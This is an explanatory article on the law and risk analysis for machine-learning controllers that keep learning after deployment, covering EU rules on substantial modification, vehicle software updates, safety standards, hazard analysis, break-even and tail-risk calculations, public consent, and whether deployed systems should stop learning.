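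Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider had determined it by the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the first assessment must have covered the changes.

A provider cannot list a network's future weights, so a workable plan would presumably state limits and tests. A hospital's plan might keep the heating valve between 20% and 70% open, test each new policy on data recorded during hard frosts, and restore the old policy if any ward stays below 18 °C for more than an hour.

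An assessor might want more than this, because Article 43 covers changes to the system "and its performance". On a strict reading, an engineer who expects a dip has to declare it. If the engineer documents an expected loss of 10% for two days and the return falls by 40%, the exception might no longer apply. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life, which is hard to reconcile with a deep dip, even a declared one.

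The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements and changed which products they cover.

| Learning system | Main EU law | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in road traffic management or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment, such as a reactor vessel, if the equipment needs third-party assessment | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
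| Industrial robot or other machine | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with further AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Car | Vehicle type approval | Already applies |

Much depends on what counts as a *safety component*. The Omnibus excludes systems used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The controller in the earlier reactor example was meant only to save energy, but it could cause a runaway, so it would probably count as a safety component. The wording still leaves room for an operator with an independent emergency shutdown to argue that a failure of the controller would endanger nobody.

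Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether a year of learning counts as such a change.

### Machinery

For machines, the Omnibus moved most of the requirements out of the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French occupational-risk organisation, calls the Machinery Regulation the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission must add requirements to that Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and incident reporting. The list of provisions it must reflect does not include Article 43, which contains the AI Act's exception for planned learning, so the exception does not automatically carry over.

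The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines substantial modification more narrowly. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also make certain additional protection necessary, such as new guards that require changes to the safety control system. A change that makes a robot worse at soldering does not meet this definition if the existing guards still suffice.

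The regulation also sets specific conditions for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour":

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software that performs safety functions must allow recording of its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

On the motor production line described earlier, the task might be to insert and solder cables, and the movement space might be a box above the workbench. The robot could not reach over the aisle, but it could learn a better path inside the box and could still ruin motors there.

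The regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". This protects people during a performance dip, but not the product.

A change that seems harmless can also break this rule. Suppose a sensor triggers a stop when a person comes within 0.6 m of a robot arm, and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 m in that time. If the policy learns to swing the arm faster and stopping now takes 0.5 seconds, the person covers 0.8 m and can reach the arm while it is still moving. The protective distance is now too short, even though the policy has not changed the sensor's settings. The manufacturer therefore needs a speed limit that the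 learner cannot change.

The strictest rules apply to machine learning that itself performs a safety function. The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists self-evolving safety components among the products that need third-party assessment. A safety filter that keeps learning would fall into this category, but a policy that moves a robot behind a conventional light curtain does not do so merely because it learns. Engineers therefore have both legal and technical reasons to keep the filter fixed. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether a filter trained once and then frozen would also count.

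The EU Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess hazards they can foresee from the way a machine is meant to evolve. A performance dip during learning is foreseeable, so the assessment should cover it. The safeguards also should not depend on a worker watching the robot for weeks, because the regulation tells designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Such monitoring failed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber automated test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian while its safety operator was looking at her phone.

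A factory that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer and has a manufacturer's duties. Machinery specially designed for research and temporary laboratory use is exempt. This exemption might cover an experimental laser welder but would not cover a robot learning on a production line.

### Vehicles

The Machinery Regulation excludes cars, and the AI Act applies to them mostly indirectly. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Until then, a car that learns falls under *type approval*, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle and the manufacturer must make every car match the approved type.

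UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies, covers software updates. It defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including any change to its configuration parameters. For each update, the manufacturer must:

1. record which software versions the update affects and which vehicles will receive it;
2. check whether the update affects any feature covered by the type approval;
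3. if it does, apply to the authority for an extension or a new approval where necessary;
4. make sure that a vehicle returns to its previous version or a safe state if installation fails.

A policy that learns while driving doesn't fit this procedure. If it updates once a second, it produces 3,600 versions an hour, and nobody can check each one before the car uses it. If 1,000 cars learn separately, they soon have 1,000 different policies, although the authority approved a single type. The regulation doesn't explicitly ban learning in use, but it is hard to see how a manufacturer could comply while changing safety-relevant behaviour this way. Training centrally and releasing fixed versions, as Waymo does, is much easier to reconcile with the regulation.

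The return to a previous version in step 4 applies only when an installation fails, so the manufacturer needs a separate rollback rule for updates that install correctly but make the vehicle drive badly.

UN rules on automated driving put more weight on the manufacturer's own safety evidence. In January 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles endorsed a draft global regulation and sent it forward for a vote that June. The draft combines tests, a *safety case* (a structured argument that the system is safe), an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring of vehicles in use. This approach could accommodate frequent releases better than a fixed list of tests. But a safety case describes a particular system, so its evidence may not hold once further training changes the policy.

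Article 39 of the EU type-approval regulation, under which Tesla assembled its European evidence, also allows approval of technology that existing rules did not anticipate, if the manufacturer shows at least an equivalent level of safety. A company could in principle apply with a car that learns in use, but it would have to show this for policies the car has not learned yet.

In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a vehicle after sale and require a recall if it finds a safety defect. Federal law therefore requires no approval before a company changes its driving policy, whether through a software release or through learning on the road. States can add conditions. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing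 without one and public deployment.

The United States relies on companies to prevent performance dips and on regulators to respond to them. The 20-minute dip in the earlier fleet example would have ended long before regulators could open an investigation.

### Learning before approval

The AI Act exempts research and development done before a system goes on the market or into use, but not testing in real-world conditions. The European Union's Omnibus added Article 60a, which lets member states permit such tests for products including cars and machinery. The developer must agree on a testing plan with the authority, and qualified people must oversee the test. If a serious incident occurs, the developer must reduce the risk immediately or suspend the test.

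A test may last six months and can be extended once for another six. A controller that decides once an hour would need sixteen months to recover, as calculated earlier, so the permission would run out first.

Article 60a also requires informed consent from the test's subjects, but the Act defines a subject as someone who participates in the test. This definition presumably covers a passenger but not a cyclist in the next lane.

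The stated purpose of these tests is to verify that a system meets the Act's requirements. A system that learns throughout the test changes as it goes, and Article 60a does not specify which version the results describe. A developer could avoid this problem by letting the policy learn under supervision and then freezing it for the test. The learning stage would still expose people to the performance dip, so the developer would need permission for that stage too.

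### Technical standards

Standards describe in engineering terms how to meet these broad duties. They are usually voluntary, but a product that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Until such standards exist for AI under the Machinery Regulation, the Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on those recognised under the AI Act.

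For road vehicles, an assessor would start with three standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera system misclassifies a shadow. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both to AI in series-production vehicles. A performance dip during learning resembles the hazards in ISO 21448 because the car drives worse even though its computer is working as designed.

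The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Its requirements for stopping, speed and contact with people apply however the robot chooses its movements. A learning policy can therefore operate within these limits and still do its job poorly.

In process plants, IEC 61511 covers the automatic systems that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. It calls for these systems to be independent of ordinary control and formally reviewed before anyone modifies them. American process safety rules also require *management of change*, a written review before a plant changes its technology or procedures. If a controller changes its policy every night, the plant has to decide what that review covers. Reviewing the learning method and its permitted range once is practical, but it doesn't show that any particular night's policy is safe.

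### A hazard analysis for learned policies

Conventional hazard analysis often examines a system component by component, which is difficult when one neural network makes all the decisions. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to this problem. STPA treats accidents as failures of control and looks for actions that would be dangerous in a particular situation, even if every component works.

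The adapted method has six main steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Divide the task into phases, such as take-off, avoiding obstacles and landing.
3. Train the policy on the whole task, then test it on each phase separately.
4. Identify unsafe actions in each phase. The controller may fail to act, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or act too weakly or for too long.
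5. Disturb the system, for example with wind or sensor noise, to find out when these actions occur.
6. Set operating limits, improve the reward or training, and repeat the analysis.

For hospital heating, the hazards identified in step 4 might include a valve that stays shut as a ward cools towards 18 °C, or one that opens an hour late. These hazards remain relevant however often the policy changes.

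The method was demonstrated on a simulated delivery drone trained for 20 million steps. The drone's success at flying around a single tree depended strongly on the wind.

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90% of flights. With one tree and no wind, it succeeded in every flight but still came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m, a safety violation that the success rate did not reflect.

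Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s under conditions close to those in training, but the 20 flights per test they describe are too few to support that. A 95% success rate means one failure in 20 flights, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. Even with no failures, it could be as high as 14%. The researchers propose further training in wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but do not report whether these changes worked.

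The method analyses a policy that has finished its initial training, and the paper leaves online adaptation to future work. If the drone kept learning, the list of hazards would still be useful, but the success rates in the table could be out of date after one update. An operator could repeat the 100 simulated flights for every new policy before release, but it would take about 300 flights without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% at a single wind speed.

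## How to weigh the risk and decide

The law sets no numerical limit on a performance dip, so the operator has to decide whether the gain from learning justifies the risk. The operator should follow the steps below in order, to rule out any plan with an unacceptable hazard before spending weeks estimating its benefits.

1. List what could go wrong during the dip, and separate losses that money and time can repair from harm that nothing can reverse.
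2. Write down who would bear each loss and who would receive the gain.
3. Estimate the dip with the protections in place, then again with the most important protection out of action.
4. Estimate the gain, including the chance that there is none and how long it would last.
5. Compare the plan with the best alternative, which may be the present fixed policy, training in a simulator, or learning on fewer machines.
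6. Set the limits and the stopping rule before learning starts.

Step 1 comes first because trial and error is a poor way to learn about irreversible harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable. They propose that the learner instead try to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. Good rounds can't make up for a certain catastrophe, as they could in a sum of rewards, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Small risks also accumulate, so a plant with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe each day has only a 96.4% chance of avoiding it for a year.

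The main negative result is that, in general, any learner either keeps asking a mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the learner needs help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to learners that also have to earn reward. These learners follow an ordinary algorithm most of the time and ask for help in unfamiliar situations. In a plant, the mentor could be an engineer or a trusted controller, but it has to know the danger already.

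A practical test for step 1 is whether the system can return to its earlier state. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) notes that conventional algorithms assume a suitable policy can eventually reach any state from any other, which is false after a catastrophic action. For example, a factory can replace scrapped parts but can't reverse a worker's death in a fire.

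### Break-even in the factory

In the earlier scrap example, a dip cost €16,800 on a line that makes 600 parts an hour, each worth €40. Suppose the policy recovers this time, and scrap settles at 1.5% instead of the original 2%. The gain is

600 × €40 × (0.02 − 0.015) = €120 an hour

and the dip pays for itself in 16,800/120 = 140 hours. If one attempt in five brings no gain, the expected gain falls to €96 an hour and the break-even point moves to 175 hours.

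So far every loss is recoverable, and the company that bears the losses also receives the gain. Now suppose a fire on the line would cost €50 million. An emergency shutdown normally prevents it, but fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the shutdown is needed once during the dip, the chance of a fire is 0.1% and its expected cost is €50,000, about three times the cost of the scrap.

| What the estimate includes | Expected cost | Expected gain per hour | Break-even |
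|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap only | €16,800 | €120 | 140 hours |
| One attempt in five brings no gain | €16,800 | €96 | 175 hours |
| Also a 0.1% chance of a €50 million accident | €66,800 | €96 | 696 hours |
| The same, with a 1% chance | €516,800 | €96 | 5,383 hours |

The last row shows what happens if the dip triggers the shutdown ten times instead of once. A dip makes the policy worse and also makes the system rely on the shutdown more often, so an engineer who uses the shutdown's normal yearly failure rate will underestimate the risk.

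The gain also has to last long enough to make up for the dip. If the factory changes to a different part after 600 hours and the policy has to start learning again, the plan in the third row never breaks even.

### Why the average is not enough

The plan breaks even after 696 hours, or 29 days of continuous production, which many managers would find attractive. But the same arithmetic can justify much larger risks. The expected gain over a full year is about €841,000, so a manager who went by the average alone would accept up to about a 1.6% chance of the accident. If 60 factories each took a 1.6% risk, about one of them would have the fire.

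Many people would reject the plan even at 0.1%. A small company might not survive a €50 million loss to collect the later gains that are supposed to offset it. The people near the machine would bear the physical risk, while the owners would receive most of the savings on scrap. The 0.1% is also only an estimate, and the company would need about 3,000 dips without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher.

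A hard limit on the probability of an accident deals with the first two objections. Suppose the company allows a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 per attempt. The plan's risk is 100 times that, so it fails however long the line runs. A second, independent shutdown that stops 99 out of 100 remaining accidents would bring the plan just within the limit. The expected cost of an accident would fall to €500 and the break-even point to 180 hours, not counting the price of the new shutdown. The company can then use averages to choose among the plans that meet the limit.

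The estimate is still uncertain even with the limit in place. If both shutdowns rely on the same temperature sensor, they may fail together, in which case the factor of 100 no longer applies. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues accept that a fallback controller may exist but think a learning system should not explicitly rely on it. This is a good reason to repeat the estimate assuming the main protection has failed. If disaster is then nearly certain, the policy isn't ready to learn on the real machine.

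Choosing the number is a judgement about acceptable risk, but the plant's existing risk can help guide it. If the plant already has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a fire each year, ten learning attempts a year at 1 in 100,000 each would double that risk.

### Measures beyond the average

Researchers often limit the average total safety cost, partly because it has the same mathematical form as the return. But a policy can meet that limit even when its outcomes vary widely between runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which one action earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage each time, and another action ends the run. Under a strict limit of 5 units, the best policy takes the damaging action exactly five times. Under an average limit of 5, the best policy takes it with probability 5/6 at each step. A sixth of its runs then cause no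 damage, but about 16% cause at least 10 units and nearly 3% cause at least 20.

The 0.1% chance of a fire shows how differently the common measures treat a rare disaster.

| Measure of the loss | Dip with no fire risk | Dip with a 0.1% chance of a €50 million fire |
|---|---|---|
| Average | €16,800 | €66,800 |
| 99th percentile, which 1% of cases can exceed | €16,800 | €16,800 |
| Average of the worst 1% of cases | €16,800 | about €5 million |
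| Probability of a fire | 0 | 0.1% |

The 99th percentile doesn't reflect the fire, because the fire is rarer than 1 in 100. The average of the worst cases, called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), does. Fires make up a tenth of the worst 1% of outcomes, so a €50 million fire adds €5 million to that average.

An average suits small, frequent losses that fall on the same party, such as scrap or wasted heat. CVaR suits losses whose size matters, such as when a company wants to know whether it could survive a bad outcome. CVaR would rise tenfold if the fire cost €500 million, but the probability of a fire would stay at 0.1%. A probability limit is better for outcomes that should almost never happen, such as a death, because nobody has to put a price on them. But it doesn't distinguish an accident that kills one person from one that kills twenty, so severe hazards need separate limits.

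A probability limit also has to specify a period. If a car makes ten decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, it makes 36,000 decisions in an hour and has about a 3.5% chance of at least one violation in that time. Wachi and colleagues therefore distinguish limits on each step from limits on a whole run. They also point out that the probability of entering a forbidden state at any time during a run can't exceed the expected number of steps spent in forbidden states. If a controller averages 0.001 such steps per run, the chance of any violation is at most 0.1%. The true chance may be far lower, because a single violation can last many steps.

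The strictest kind of limit must hold with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) describes this as much stronger than a limit on the average or on CVaR. It suits physical limits that a filter can enforce directly, such as a robot arm's maximum speed, but the guarantee holds only where the filter's model is accurate.

Choosing a measure does not guarantee that a learner will respect it during the dip. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that common methods generally don't guarantee that their limits hold throughout learning. They offer one that does, within a margin of error and with high probability, and it can handle a limit on the probability of an accident. Before each update, it has to run the current policy often enough to estimate the safety measure. The number of runs must be at least

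N = 2B² × ln(4/δ) / ε²

where B is the largest possible value of the measure for one run, ε is the sampling error and δ is the chance that the estimates for one update are worse than that. If a run counts as 1 when it is unsafe and 0 when it is safe, B is 1. For a sampling error of one percentage point and 95% confidence over 100 updates, δ is 0.0005, and each update needs about 180,000 runs. The method needs even more to estimate how a change in the policy would affect safety.

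No factory could run that many trials on a real machine, and the margin of one percentage point is a thousand times larger than the limit of 1 in 100,000 in the fire example. Mestres and colleagues trained in simulation, then moved the finished policies to a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. They acknowledge that some assumptions behind the guarantee did not hold in those experiments. Evidence about rare accidents on real equipment has to come mostly from analyzing the protections.

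### Break-even on the road

In the earlier fleet example, a 20-minute dip across 1,000 cars causes an expected 0.63 extra crashes. Suppose that after the dip the policy crashes 10% less often than before. The old rate was one crash per 500,000 km, so the improvement prevents one crash per 5 million km. The fleet offsets the dip after

0.63 × 5 million ≈ 3.2 million km

which takes it about 63 hours at 50 km/h.

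This is a strong argument for learning, and a company could fairly add that delay also causes crashes. With all 1,000 cars driving day and night, each hour of delay means 0.01 more crashes that the improvement would have prevented. The table compares four plans on that basis, assuming that all three ways of learning lead to the same 10% improvement and that training in a simulator takes three weeks.

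| Plan | Extra crashes in the dip | Crashes not prevented while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cars learn at once | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Ten cars learn, then test the new policy for eight hours | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Train in a simulator for three weeks | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Keep the old policy for a year | 0 | 88 | 88 |

Keeping the old policy is by far the worst plan in the table, so refusing to learn isn't necessarily the cautious choice. But learning on ten cars could achieve the same gain as learning on the whole fleet, with about a seventh of the total crashes. Comparing the full-fleet plan only with keeping the old policy would have made full-fleet learning look much better than it is.

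The comparison with the simulator depends on uncertain figures. Training in a simulator becomes the better choice if the dip is more than eight times as bad as assumed, or if the expected improvement is below about 1.3%. The assumed 20-fold increase in crashes during the dip was only a guess, so it could be wrong by a factor of eight. A company that already has a new version almost ready in its simulator would also wait much less than three weeks.

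The gain is even harder to verify than the dip. To have a four-in-five chance of confirming a 10% fall in crashes at the usual 95% confidence level, the fleet would have to drive about 300 million km, which would take about eight months of nonstop driving. By this calculation, the gain would offset the dip in under three days, but the company could not confirm that from crash data until long afterwards. If the true improvement is zero, nothing would offset the 0.63 crashes. A cautious company would therefore require good evidence of improvement from simulation or near misses before counting any benefit.

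### People who never agreed to the risk

The break-even calculation adds up crashes but doesn't account for who is in them. A cyclist hit in the first 20 minutes doesn't benefit when somebody else avoids a crash a week later. People who use the same streets every day could expect to gain over time, if the estimates are right, but a tourist who is in the city only on the day of the dip is exposed to the risk without the later benefit.

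Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, compare public testing with medicine, where it would be grossly irresponsible to test a vaccine's safety while already giving it to everyone. They want developers to obtain better informed consent, keep existing safeguards in place, and strengthen reporting of harmful events. Their main example is the Uber crash in Tempe, where the company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. The safety driver was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no charges.

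Consent is realistic for passengers but not for everyone else on the road. Van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that it may be impossible to identify everyone a new technology could affect. Even if the company could ask them all, requiring individual consent would let any one person veto a project with large benefits for the rest. And if the risks are unknown, nobody can give people the information they need to decide.

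Van de Poel discusses a proposal to publish the information widely and let a group representing the affected people consent for them. He objects that requiring a unanimous vote would bring back the veto, while a majority vote may no longer count as informed consent. He prefers to start from four broader principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Letting a city council refuse or stop a trial would respect residents' autonomy to some degree, although it wouldn't amount to consent from each of them.

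Others doubt that consent should be the standard. *Experiments and Consent* (2019), a blog post written after criticism of Uber's road tests, observes that informed consent is the rule in academia and medicine but isn't required or even customary in most other fields. Common practice doesn't settle what organisations should do with a machine that can kill. A stronger argument against requiring consent is that ordinary drivers also put strangers at risk without asking. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* notes that people widely assume this is permissible, though philosophers have given the question little critical attention.

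The comparison with ordinary driving supports some learning on public roads, but not a deep dip in performance. People tolerate the risk from a competent driver, but not from one who is 20 times as likely to crash. A reasonable rule would be that a learning car, with its protections working, must never be more dangerous to others than the cars already on the road. Under this rule, later benefits to the public wouldn't justify a dangerous first 20 minutes. The ten-car plan would also fail, despite its low total risk, unless a safety driver or filter kept the risk from each car at a normal level.

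In a factory, the people at risk are easier to identify. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to workplaces, where employees live with the consequences of new systems. A company can tell the workers on the motor line when a robot will be learning and ask for their agreement. Their consent is worth less if they fear losing their jobs, so they also need to be able to refuse without penalty. Neighbours of a chemical plant are in much the same position as the cyclist, because an explosion would affect them whether or not they had agreed.

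### Should a deployed system ever stop learning?

So far the decision has concerned a single period of learning, but Behdin and colleagues argue that many systems should never stop learning. They limit the claim to *measurable deployment*, where the real world is too complex for the learner to find a policy that is best in every future situation, but the learner still receives a trustworthy reward after deployment. Under these conditions, a learner that stops will eventually do worse than one that keeps adapting.

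A fixed policy can become outdated when equipment or surroundings change, as when a joint wears. The system's own actions can also change its surroundings. For example, a driver sent to one part of town is no longer available in another. The operator may change the goal, or situations may arise that never occurred in training, including rare disasters.

The paper demonstrates the first of these with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. The learner has to swing the pendulum upright and hold it there during one continuous run of 250,000 steps. The researchers saved a copy of the policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the continual learner. On the rusting one, the copies got worse because they had never learned to push hard enough, while the continual learner stayed close to the best possible performance.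 The pattern held across 30 runs.

The commercial results are also substantial. Lyft's matching system, which updates itself from live results, added more than $30 million a year in revenue. When the code-suggestion tool Cursor Tab learned from its users, it made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them 28% more often.

Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed policy has risks too, even if engineers test it thoroughly, because it either deteriorates or needs people to intervene. This is a fair point, since a test report from last year gives little assurance about a machine that has changed since. For policies that keep learning, they recommend supervision, with continuous monitoring of safety limits and a fallback policy that can take over.

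Supporters of fixed releases can accept nearly all of this. Their best argument is that a company can keep learning without letting an untested policy control the machine. If it releases fixed versions to a few machines first, as described earlier, everyone knows which policy is running and which tests it has passed. With continual updates, the policy may have changed by the time engineers read the results of even a careful test.

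The rusting pendulum doesn't test this alternative, because each frozen copy stays frozen. Regular updates can make a large difference. Suppose wear on the factory line raises scrap by 0.1 percentage points a month, adding €24 to the hourly cost each month. Over a year, a policy that never changes would lose about €1.26 million compared with one that adapts perfectly. A new release every month that fully corrects for the wear would reduce the loss to about €8,760 a month, or €105,000 a year. A continual learner that has one €16,800 dip every two months would lose nearly as much, before counting any safety risk.

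If scrap rose by a full percentage point a month, monthly releases would lose the company €87,600 a month, and continual learning could be worth several performance dips. The company could also release more often, so the choice depends largely on how fast the system changes compared with how fast the company can test a new version. Release cycles can be much shorter than a month. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a new Tab model and collect fresh data, which is closer to a rapid series of releases than to a policy that changes with every action. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning if the system decides when to retrain.

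There is also little evidence about how continual learners behave over long periods. In *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual way of testing them, in which researchers choose the settings that work best over the full length of an experiment and then report results for the same length. In Atari games, for instance, researchers may try each setting for 200 million frames and report the score at that point. Mesbahi and colleagues point out that such results don't show whether the learner would keep working for longer. Mesbahi also co-wrote the paper that favours continual learning, so this criticism doesn't come from an opponent of the approach.

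For now, fixed and tested releases are the better default for cars and hazardous plants. Continual learning needs a reward the operator can trust, and many factories don't have one because their quality results come late or rely on a substitute measurement. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a failing sensor can corrupt what the system learns. Continual learning makes more sense where conditions change within hours, the reward is prompt and reliable, and the worst mistake is cheap to repair. A laser welder with a supply of test steel could meet those conditions.

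### Setting the limits beforehand

An operator who waits until the dip to decide how much loss to accept will find it hard to stop. Suppose a successful policy would save €120,000 over the factory line's remaining 1,000 hours, and each hour of the dip costs €2,400. Another hour then seems worthwhile if it has at least a 2% chance of bringing recovery. An optimistic engineer could believe that every hour, and after 50 hours the losses would equal the whole saving.

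A budget fixed in advance prevents this, but it must also count the bad parts that nobody has inspected yet. If the factory allows a loss of €24,000, or ten hours of the dip, and four hours' production is waiting in stock for inspection, €9,600 of the loss has not yet been recorded. Staff therefore have to stop when the recorded loss reaches €14,400.

Different harms need different rules. Going slightly over a scrap limit may be worth a large improvement. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe methods that learn a policy for each possible level of a limit, so the operator can see how much additional return a looser limit would bring. This is a sensible way to set a limit on scrap or discomfort, but a bad way to set one on fires, because the people who would be hurt have no say in the decision.

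For the factory line, the written plan might read:

- **Before starting:** the policy has to match the old controller in simulation and on recorded data, and both shutdowns have to pass a test.
- **Scrap:** restore the old policy if the recorded loss reaches €14,400, or if scrap is still above 2% after three days.
- **Danger:** stop learning at once if either shutdown operates or anyone is hurt, and find the cause before restarting.
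- **Authority:** the shift supervisor can stop the learning without asking the project team.

The last rule matters because the project team has the most to gain from carrying on. The supervisor also needs to know that nobody will complain about a false alarm.

After stopping an attempt, the team should reconsider the decision before trying again. If it expected one attempt in five to fail, the chance of two failures in a row was only 4%. The team may have been unlucky, but its original estimate was more likely too optimistic, in which case it needs to redo the break-even calculation based on that estimate.
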